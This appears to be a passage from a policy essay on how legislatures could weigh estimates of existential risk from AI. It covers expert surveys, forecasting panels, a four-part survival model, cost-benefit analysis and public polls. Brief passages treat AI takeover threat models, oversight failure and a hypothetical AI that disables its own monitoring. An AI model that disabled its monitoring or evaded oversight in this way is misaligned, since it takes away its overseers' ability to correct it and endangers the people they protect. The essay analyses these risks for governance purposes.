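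It might also leave out future people. Barrett and Schmidt defend "institutional longtermism", the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority when people build or reform institutions. They find it easier to defend than the corresponding view about individuals. One person's donation may have a tiny chance of mattering, but the American government spends about $6 trillion a year, and constitutions can last for centuries. People also expect legislators to be impartial in a way they don't expect of parents.

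Longtermism is in tension with the usual theories of legitimacy, which require the consent of the governed, a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, or a fair democratic procedure. Citizens may vote against the interests of people in the distant future. Some philosophers answer that when the stakes are high enough, good results outweigh the intrinsic value of democracy, and Barrett and Schmidt cite John Halstead's claim that nearly every major theory of democracy implies this. If he is right, existential risk could make every democrat care only about results. But democracy still produces better results than its existing rivals, as far as anyone has measured. Most theorists also deny that a state can become legitimate just by doing enough good.

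Future people can't take part in today's decisions, which might count in favour of more democracy if someone could represent them. Ludvig Beckman objects that present governments don't rule over future people, who can repeal any law they inherit. His objection works for tax law but not for an AI training run that goes catastrophically wrong, because future people would then never exist or would have lost the power to change anything. Their interests support caution about irreversible steps but don't entitle anyone alive to rule on their behalf.

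### Dividing the work

Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert and public decision-making, which can take several forms. Experts could handle some cases and the public others, or both could work on the same case, with citizens naming the considerations that matter to them and experts adding any the citizens missed. Steingrüber and Baum also mention letting experts veto particular reasons, which would be risky here, since experts could strike out a value merely because they don't share it.

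For the training permit, a sensible division would have specialists from several institutions estimate the dangers and benefits and state their assumptions and definitions openly. They should not all depend on the company's own tests. An elected body, perhaps advised by a citizens' assembly, would decide how much risk is acceptable and could refuse the project. The company would have to meet the permit's safety requirements but could be more cautious. People with expert knowledge would then have a large role in the decision but not the final say, and minorities would remain free to use any system that was approved.

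Under this arrangement, the experts or the company could still end up making the decision. The legislature might always accept the experts' recommendation without asking what risk it implies, which would leave the decision to the experts. It might also receive the request only after the company has spent the money and trained most of the model, in which case the company has in effect already decided.

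## Contesting estimates of the risk

An insurer can estimate how likely a house is to burn down by counting how many similar houses burned down last year. Nobody can do this for human extinction, which has never happened. Suppose one adviser tells the legislature deciding on the training permit that AI has a 34% chance of destroying humanity, and another says 2%. Each number expresses how strongly the adviser believes that AI will destroy humanity. People in the field call such a number P(doom), and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating it.

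Legislators can't check estimates of extinction risk against a record, but they can ask what outcome each estimate covers, by what date, and what it assumes about future policy. The answers may partly explain why estimates differ. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's overall estimate could be lower than Irving's. If he thought that regulation had an even chance of arriving and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40%.

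### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round, with answers collected in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. AI Impacts asked respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to a Hungarian account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

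The median is the middle answer, while the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five people said 1, 5, 10, 20 and 54%, the median would be 10% and the mean 18%, much as in the real survey. A few very high answers can raise the mean, but the median stays the same however high they are. The spread of answers is more informative than either average. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

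According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median in the 2023 round was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A headline could truthfully say that the researchers' median estimate doubled in a year, even though the mean rose much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a modest share of them change their minds.

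The survey may also have missed people with different views. The team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10% of them. If the people who didn't reply would have said 5% on average, the mean for everyone would be roughly 6% (0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 5%). Nobody knows what they would have said, and they might have been more worried than those who replied. The survey team thinks it probably reached too few researchers at frontier AI companies, who know the newest systems best but publish less than they used to. All the answers predate the July 2026 attack by more than a year.

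Self-selection can have a large effect on estimates. When researchers put a similar question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who are worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event. The same problem affects a series of interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, published in autumn 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers admit the sample is unrepresentative, since they recruited through their own contacts and safety researchers were especially willing to talk.

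Respondents also probably don't have a stable number in mind. In the newest round, they gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. For the automation of all occupations, which sounds almost the same, they gave 2098, 56 years later. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey for its framing. The wording clearly matters, but more than a third of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance under every wording.

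The numbers may still overstate how seriously researchers take the danger. Portfolio mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. Someone can believe in a 10% chance of extinction and worry more about deepfakes, so the results are compatible. But that combination is odd, and it suggests that some respondents gave a number because they were asked for one.

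*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the group responded. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. For 18 of these, they put the probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years above 10%, assuming business as usual. The study defined catastrophe broadly. It could mean a million deaths, but also 100 billion dollars in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The estimates are therefore less alarming than they first appear next to the AI Impacts result.

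Asking AI systems for an estimate doesn't provide an independent second opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their answers agreed with the human median, but the models probably learned from texts that include the published surveys, so a legislator who counted them as 241 extra experts would mostly be counting the original survey again.

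### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI specialists, experienced forecasters and members of the public to make precise predictions about AI, and scores the ones that come due. In spring 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, calls the institute's polls the best available attempt at an answer. The article says nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone. Its second-best answer is that AI probably won't, although the odds remain worrying.

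In the institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, the median probability that AI specialists gave for a catastrophe of this size by 2100 was 12%. The figure for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on questions about the near future, was about 2%. That record is a reason to take their estimates seriously, but people who are good at predicting next year's elections may not be especially good at predicting extinction.

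The institute then tried to find out why the two groups disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how it brought together 11 worried specialists and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. After weeks of reading and debate, neither group had moved much towards the other. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point.

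The sceptics and the worried group disagreed far less about the distant future. When asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the risk at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon things would go wrong. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and wanted strong evidence before they would believe otherwise, while the worried group thought that a machine cleverer than people was reason enough to expect a break with the past.

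*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, offers a different explanation. According to the summary in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), experts disagree partly because some have had little exposure to the main arguments about AI safety. They also fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Better-informed advisers would therefore disagree less. But the institute's sceptics remained unconvinced after reading the arguments, so a public hearing probably won't end in agreement. A more realistic aim is to show where the advisers disagree.

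### Breaking the risk into parts

One way to find that point is to split the estimate into smaller ones. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne do this in *AI Survival Stories* by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
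- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* are the chances that they succeed, in the order above, then

P(catastrophe) = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*)

Each chance must assume that the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe have failed. For example, *o* is the chance that oversight works in a world where extremely powerful AI exists and has dangerous goals. The condition matters because the same cause can defeat several protections. Suppose alignment and oversight each work half the time overall. If they were independent, both would fail 25% of the time. But suppose companies are equally likely to be careful or to rush, and each protection works 90% of the time when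 they are careful and 10% of the time when they rush. Then both fail in 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 of cases, or 41%. An adviser who forgets the condition can greatly understate the risk.

The two advisers to the legislature might have used this model. The pessimist gives the four ways 10, 10, 40 and 30% chances of success, so her estimate of the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 34%. The optimist gives them 30, 30, 80 and 80%, so his estimate is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. The legislators can now replace one of an adviser's figures with the other adviser's and leave the rest unchanged.

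| Input replaced | Pessimist's risk (34% before) | Optimist's risk (2% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 26% | 2.5% |
| Cultural plateau | 26% | 2.5% |
| Alignment | 11% | 6% |
| Oversight | 10% | 7% |

Oversight affects the estimates most, with alignment close behind. If the pessimist accepted the optimist's figures for both, her estimate of the risk would fall to 3%, compared with 21% if she accepted his figures for both plateaus. The legislature should therefore spend most of its hearing on whether people can align powerful systems and catch the ones that go wrong, since discussing whether progress will stall would change little.

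Oversight matters most partly because the advisers are 50 points apart on it and only 40 points apart on alignment. If the pessimist instead raised each of her inputs by ten points, one at a time, the change to alignment would matter most, lowering her estimate of the risk to 28%. This is because the model multiplies the chances of failure, so the effect of a change depends on how much it reduces the chance of failure proportionally. Going from 80% to 90% confidence in oversight halves the risk, because the chance of failure drops from 20% to 10%. An adviser who claims 90% where a colleague claims 80% should have to explain the difference, even though it looks small.

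Cultural plateau also differs from the other inputs, because the legislature can influence it by voting for a ban or negotiating one with other countries. Legislators should therefore ask for estimates of the risk with and without a ban.

In the authors' own examples, the risk is about 66% if every way of surviving has a 10% chance of success, about 6% if each has a 50% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. They think the 90% estimates are unreasonably confident and that the risk is probably at least 5%. To keep the risk below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must still give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75%.

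The estimate depends heavily on the time frame. The model covers a few thousand years, and the authors argue that even small risks accumulate over that period. Oversight that had a 99.9% chance of working each year would have about a 99% chance of lasting ten years but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand. A legislator considering the risk over decades could accept the whole argument and still arrive at a far lower estimate, much as the sceptics did in the forecasting study.

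People also disagree when they split the risk into parts. Joseph Carlsmith proposed a model that multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to catastrophe, and *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes* notes that reviewers who used it reached estimates that differed by a factor of about a million. Such a model still lets readers see which step caused the difference.

### What the model leaves out

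Leonard Dung, another philosopher, objects that humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list. Many superhuman AI systems might exist at once, some of them misaligned and beyond anyone's control, but the others might stop any one of them from destroying humanity. Humans are in a similar position today, since no single person can kill everyone and it is hard to organise a large group to do it.

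Dung points out that adding a fifth category, "anything else", doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. He concludes that the model gives only an upper bound on the risk. If a forgotten way of surviving had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the pessimist's 34% would fall to 27%. With a 50% chance, it would fall to 17%.

Dung suggests pairing the model with the traditional method, which describes particular ways AI could destroy humanity and adds up their probabilities. That method probably misses some ways too, so it gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. A public body could demand this easy check of any adviser. But the bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. If the pessimist is too confident in oversight, the true risk could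 exceed her upper bound even though her list is incomplete.

In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the fifth way of surviving and agree that their model in principle gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare estimating the risk to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter may have missed some reason for staying away, but probably not an important one. The comparison is weak on the point that matters most, because people know from experience why their friends skip parties, and nobody has experience of living alongside superhuman machines.

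In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc (2025) disputes one of the inputs instead, arguing that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. States have conflicting goals and seek power, yet they rarely destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states hold back because they fear retaliation, and that people may have no way to threaten a vastly more powerful AI. If Svarc is right, the pessimist's 40% for alignment is too low, and the table shows that raising it would change her result a great deal.

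The definition of catastrophe is also a problem. It includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives, but not the case in which AI systems rule politically and let people live more or less as they like. Voters who count that case as a catastrophe would have to add its probability to the model's result, so for them 34% might be too low, regardless of what Dung says.

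Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, goes further and questions this kind of "linear" model, in which one layer of protection follows another. He distinguishes risk, where one can state a probability, from uncertainty, where one may not be able to. If the future of AI is uncertain in this sense, the arithmetic above looks more precise than it is.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for ignoring such estimates when making policy. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An analyst can count similar cases, but nothing in the past is similar enough to the arrival of superintelligence. An analyst can calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with the paths of asteroids, but AI has no such theory. Finally, an analyst can rely on personal judgement, but Narayanan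 and Kapoor think nobody can show that any forecaster is good at judging events this rare.

Even a long track record is weak evidence about which estimate of a small risk is right. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. The probability of that outcome is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. The 100 cases therefore favour the second forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5, and for extinction there will never be 100 cases.

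Their other argument concerns legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think one group's guess is such a reason, even when it is expressed as a percentage. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers one reply, using the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example. The engineers who warned NASA before the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either, but they used their judgement because NASA had to decide whether to launch. The paper argues that whenever a choice is unavoidable, decision-makers have to work with rough and contested probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) makes the more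 theoretical point that decision theory requires a rational person to represent uncertainty with probabilities.

Another objection is that the prospect of a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely, would justify banning almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that AI is different because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That answer assumes those probabilities deserve some trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

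Narayanan and Kapoor are right about precise numbers. A legislature that would accept an estimate of 30% should not refuse a permit because a model gave 34%. But their argument also counts against reassuring numbers, since it makes an estimate of 0.01% as unjustified as one of 10%, and a legislature that grants the permit is acting as though the risk were low. They would answer that in a free society the government has to justify restricting an activity, and people don't have to justify pursuing it. That is a good rule for most products, but it is less convincing when a company's project could kill people who never agreed to it.

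The legislature often doesn't need a precise estimate. If it would refuse the permit at any risk above 1%, it would refuse on either the pessimist's estimate or the optimist's. If it would accept a risk of up to 10%, the permit depends on which of them is right, and their disagreement is worth a hearing. If they still disagree after the hearing, the decision rule determines whether the legislature should average their estimates or act on the higher one.

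### A procedure for contesting an estimate

A procedure can make mistakes in an estimate easier to find, but it can't make the estimate correct. A public body should begin by having every adviser publish the assumptions behind their number, including the definition of catastrophe, the end date, the policies they expect, and a range for each input. These ranges also show how uncertain the result is. For example, someone who gives each of four ways of surviving a 5 to 25% chance ends up with a risk of anywhere from about 32 to 81%.

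The body should also publish data. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces Tom Adamczewski's new analysis of the AI Impacts survey. He released his code so that anyone could repeat or change his calculations. Four researchers from the research group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November 2026 METR reported that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that it could help competitors. A legislature could let sworn experts from both sides read such evidence in private. If the company refused, the legislators should give the claim less weight.

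Next, the body should appoint opposing experts, with equal budgets and equal access to the evidence. One team would argue that the risk is high and the other that it is low. Both would have to fill in the same model and explain the input on which they differ most. A single mixed panel tends to settle on a compromise figure that hides the disagreement. Each team should also look at evidence from outside its model. According to *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, people who discussed an adjustable version of Carlsmith's model recommended giving such evidence as much weight as the model's own result. They mentioned, for example, that financial markets weren't behaving as if AI would soon transform the economy. Market evidence goes out of date quickly, so the teams would have to recheck it.

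All the experts should disclose their interests, including friendships and marriages. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the interview series to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. The field is also small. Mother Jones notes that Paul Christiano, who warns of a disaster within months, sits on OpenAI's board and is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. None of this refutes what they say, and a company employee who calls the danger small has an interest too. But a legislature that heard from Christiano, Cotra and METR might think their opinions were more independent than they are.

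Before the hearing ends, each side should name observations that would change its estimate, and say by how much. Otherwise, either could explain away almost any event. Suppose both advisers agree that an AI system would be four times as likely to try to disable its own monitoring, unprompted, in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. If a system did this, the optimist's odds of catastrophe would rise from 2:98 to 8:98, which would raise his estimate from 2% to about 7.5%. The pessimist's estimate would rise from 34% to about 67%. They would still be far apart, but each would have kept a promise that the public could check.

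The observations have to arrive while there is still time to act. Irving (2026) fears in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that certainty will come only when it is too late. Early signs, such as how often independent testers catch sabotage they planted themselves, are less conclusive but more useful. A lack of accidents is weak evidence, since both advisers would expect a few quiet years before a catastrophe.

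The last step is to set a review date and decide in advance what will happen if nobody holds the review. For the training permit, the date should fall before the company starts its next, larger training run, and the permit could lapse if no review has taken place by then. Estimates go out of date quickly. The newest AI Impacts results were more than 18 months old when they came out, and Christiano's warning concerned the following six months. By May 2027, anyone will be able to see whether the disaster he thought reasonably likely has happened, although if it hasn't, that would not prove his estimate wrong.

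The clearest sign that this process has failed is a single number circulating without its range or definition. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called 5% the mean prediction in the 2023 survey, but it was the median, and the mean was three times as high. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported the Delphi study as finding "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm from AI, but the experts had given more than 10% to each of 18 separate risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%. They surely aren't, so the right figure lies somewhere between 10% and nearly 100%. A minister who repeats the 10% without knowing whether it refers to a million deaths or a hundred billion dollars has not understood the estimate.

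Other signs take longer to notice. An adviser may give the same estimate for the next ten years as for the next thousand, or both teams of experts may turn out to have worked for the same company. The estimate may also stay at exactly 10% from one review to the next, even though one of the observations that was supposed to change it has occurred.

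## Setting priorities and budgets among risks

A government has to decide how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. The money could also go to safer roads, or to catching AI systems that wrongly refuse people loans. Road accidents and wrongful loan refusals are happening now, and their victims can complain to a legislator, whereas extinction may never happen but would kill everyone. Cost-benefit analysis compares such different harms by giving each a monetary value. A longtermist would also count the value of all the future lives that extinction would prevent. The government can also ask the public which risks should come first.

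### Pricing a small cut in the risk

Cost-benefit analysis starts from the risks people accept in ordinary life. Suppose workers will take on an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year if their employer pays them $1,420 more. Ten thousand of them would together receive $14.2 million, and on average one would die as a result. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life. It puts a price on small changes in risk across many people, not on any particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current official value as $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

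In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total risk of at least 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

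They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and, they believe, cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They don't prove this, but they find it plausible that, if we imagine a great many worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand.

The calculation itself is short. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of being among the dead. The expected number of American lives saved is therefore

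330 million × 0.001 × 5/9 ≈ 181,500 (with their rounding)

Shulman and Thornley multiply this by $7 million, the lowest official value for 2021, and get $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays immediately and the benefit arrives after ten years, so they discount it by 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion, which is enough for the package to pass a cost-benefit test. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes even for a voter who doesn't care about future generations or foreigners.

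With the current value of $14.2 million, the same cut in risk is worth $1.31 trillion after discounting, but this figure depends heavily on the size of the cut.

| Cut in the risk over ten years | American lives saved, on average | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1,815,000 | $13.1 trillion |
| 0.1 percentage points | 181,500 | $1.31 trillion |
| 0.01 percentage points | 18,150 | $131 billion |
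| 0.001 percentage points | 1,815 | $13 billion |

The $400 billion package is worth much more than it costs in the second row and less than it costs in the third. It breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, or 1 in 3,300. Two advisers might agree that a safety programme would remove a tenth of the danger, but one puts the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 1% and the other at 0.1%. The first should be willing to spend up to $1.31 trillion on the programme and the second only $131 billion. Their budgets differ tenfold because their risk estimates do, and economists can't settle that disagreement.

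The package's measures against AI risk are cheap. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. Itemised costs total about $320 billion, and nearly all the rest is for defence against pandemics. Spending $10 billion is worthwhile in every row of the table, so a legislature could fund the research without first deciding which adviser is right.

Refusing a training permit might be expensive, mostly because of lost benefits such as delayed medicines. If it is, the decision depends on how much refusal would reduce the risk. An analyst has to value the lives lost to delay at $14.2 million each, the same as the lives saved. If a year's delay cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, it would save about 18,000 Americans on average. If the delay also held back treatments that would have saved 30,000, it would fail a cost-benefit test. With a cut of 0.1 percentage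 points, it would easily pass.

The first row of the table also shows where the method stops working. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about $40,000 per American, or $160,000 for a family of four, which most families don't have. Economists measured what people pay to avoid tiny risks, so we can't assume that people would pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times as large.

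Mainstream economics doesn't guarantee a moderate answer, and some models justify far more spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* imagines a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at the very low estimates associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. For the United States, that would be around $2 trillion a year, about 50 times what Shulman and Thornley's package costs. If the planner could still choose whether to develop the technology, and extinction would happen immediately or not at all, they would accept a risk of no more than 0.28%, even with economic growth of 30% a year.

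### Who chooses the official numbers

Shulman and Thornley think their proposal is realistic partly because American agencies have had to weigh costs against benefits since the Reagan administration. Recent changes at two agencies weaken that argument. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it considered other techniques, arguing that the old figures suggested more certainty than the evidence supported (Arnold & Porter, *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking*, 2026). The following month, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on valuing lives, partly because the guidance could look like a way for the agency to inflate benefits to justify the rules it wanted. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* points out that agencies under both parties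 had relied on a broad consensus about these values for decades.

The discount rate is just as contested. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how the Biden administration replaced the old rates of 7% and 3% with a single rate of 2% in 2023. Cordes (2026), an economist who reviewed a draft of that guidance, notes that the guidance lasted only until January 2025. Over ten years, the choice between 2% and 7% changes the value of the package by a factor of about 1.6. But a life saved in a hundred years is worth about $2 million today at 2%, and only about $16,000 at 7%. By picking a discount rate, an official more or less decides how much future people matter, and few voters will notice.

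An agency that refuses to put a price on lives still makes that trade-off, less openly, when it decides how strict a rule should be. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calls calculation indispensable for exposing inconsistencies but adds that "Politics do not form a subset of mathematics." A legislature should therefore see the results calculated at several discount rates and several estimates of the risk, and then vote on which rate and estimate to use.

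### Counting people who may never exist

Longtermists object that even the 2% rate leaves out most of what is at stake. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, observe that recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future. If humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive now. On the best-known version of the argument, their lives would probably be good and more good lives make the world better, so extinction would be an overwhelming loss even apart from the deaths it caused.

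Suppose a trillion people could live in the future, a modest guess by longtermist standards, and a government valued each life at $14.2 million without discounting future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives on average. Those lives would be worth $14.2 trillion, nearly half of what the American economy produces in a year, so a cost-benefit test using these assumptions would justify almost any sacrifice to lower the risk.

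For this reason, Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should not adopt what they call a strong longtermist policy, one that treats the loss of those future lives as overwhelmingly bad. A government with this policy might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies. It might build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for these measures. Shulman and Thornley call the policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it, because most citizens would withdraw their support. They also think imposing it would be wrong.

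A longtermist can reply that caring about future people doesn't commit a government to unlimited sacrifices, any more than caring about foreigners commits it to giving away most of its budget. Governments also pass many safety rules that cost more than the official value of the lives they save, and hardly anyone calls those rules undemocratic. Both points are fair and make the position Shulman and Thornley argue against look rather extreme. But a longtermist who accepts limits still has to say how large a cut in risk justifies each billion dollars, and concern for the future doesn't provide that number.

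Shulman and Thornley also argue that the extra sacrifice would achieve little, because the best measures against extinction already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later measures have less risk left to reduce. They imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but whichever is adopted second lowers it by only a quarter of a point. Their argument is plausible for laboratories and sewage monitoring. It is less obvious for AI, where the measure that reduces the risk most might be a long ban on training, which is also among the most expensive. If so, the two policies would differ widely on AI, the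 risk that worries longtermists most.

Shulman and Thornley leave room for longtermism in the budget. Some people would pay a little to protect future generations, just as they would pay to protect a forest they will never visit, and Shulman and Thornley want the government to count that willingness as a benefit. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors might outlast a catastrophe. Longtermists could then try to persuade their fellow citizens to give more, and they might have some success. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but 50% did when researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences.

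*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) rejects cost-benefit analysis when the possible loss is total. It counts harm that lasts forever as infinite, and an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. But refusing to build AI also carries some chance of extinction, for instance from a pandemic that a better AI would have helped to stop. Since the expected harm is then infinite either way, the rule can't be used to choose between building AI and refusing to, and deciding which is more dangerous still requires comparing probabilities.

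### What people say they want

If citizens should set the limit on sacrifice, the easiest way to find out what they would accept is to ask them. Most 2026 polls show that Americans want AI to slow down. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a September survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

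A survey by Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* says the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The results, published in September 2026, were 68% in favour and 25% against. But the question combined two different policies, so a voter who wanted a short pause and no ban, or a ban and no pause, might well have said yes.

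*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports on a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. It is hard to slow down and stay ahead of a rival who doesn't, so a government following this poll would have to disappoint people on either caution or speed.

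Opinions like these predate the July 2026 attack by a rogue swarm of agents. In an August 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% favored slowing down AI development and 8% favored speeding it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports a second poll a month later, in which 63% of 1,118 respondents said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. The questions differ too much to show a trend.

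People in other countries also want oversight. Social Europe (2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in 11 rich countries, in which support for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in the United Kingdom. The article gives the fieldwork dates as both spring 2024 and 2024–2025, but either way the answers predate the events of 2026. The answers also provide little evidence about attitudes to extinction, since the more detailed questions concerned jobs. People wanted strict rules most when automation destroyed jobs without raising profits, and least when it also created new jobs.

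Extinction is not what most people fear first from AI, which matters for setting priorities. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives much higher figures for hacking (73%), lost jobs (65%) and greater inequality (54%). Still, a third of the country is a lot of people to see a high risk of everyone's death. Respondents may also be reasonable to rank extinction below hacking, because they were rating how high each risk was, not how bad the result would be.

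In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters to rate separately the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from discrimination to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did. When asked "what should we do about risks from advanced AI?", voters also preferred a slower pace than experts did. The expert sample was small, because only 1.5% of the 8,000 experts the team emailed took part.

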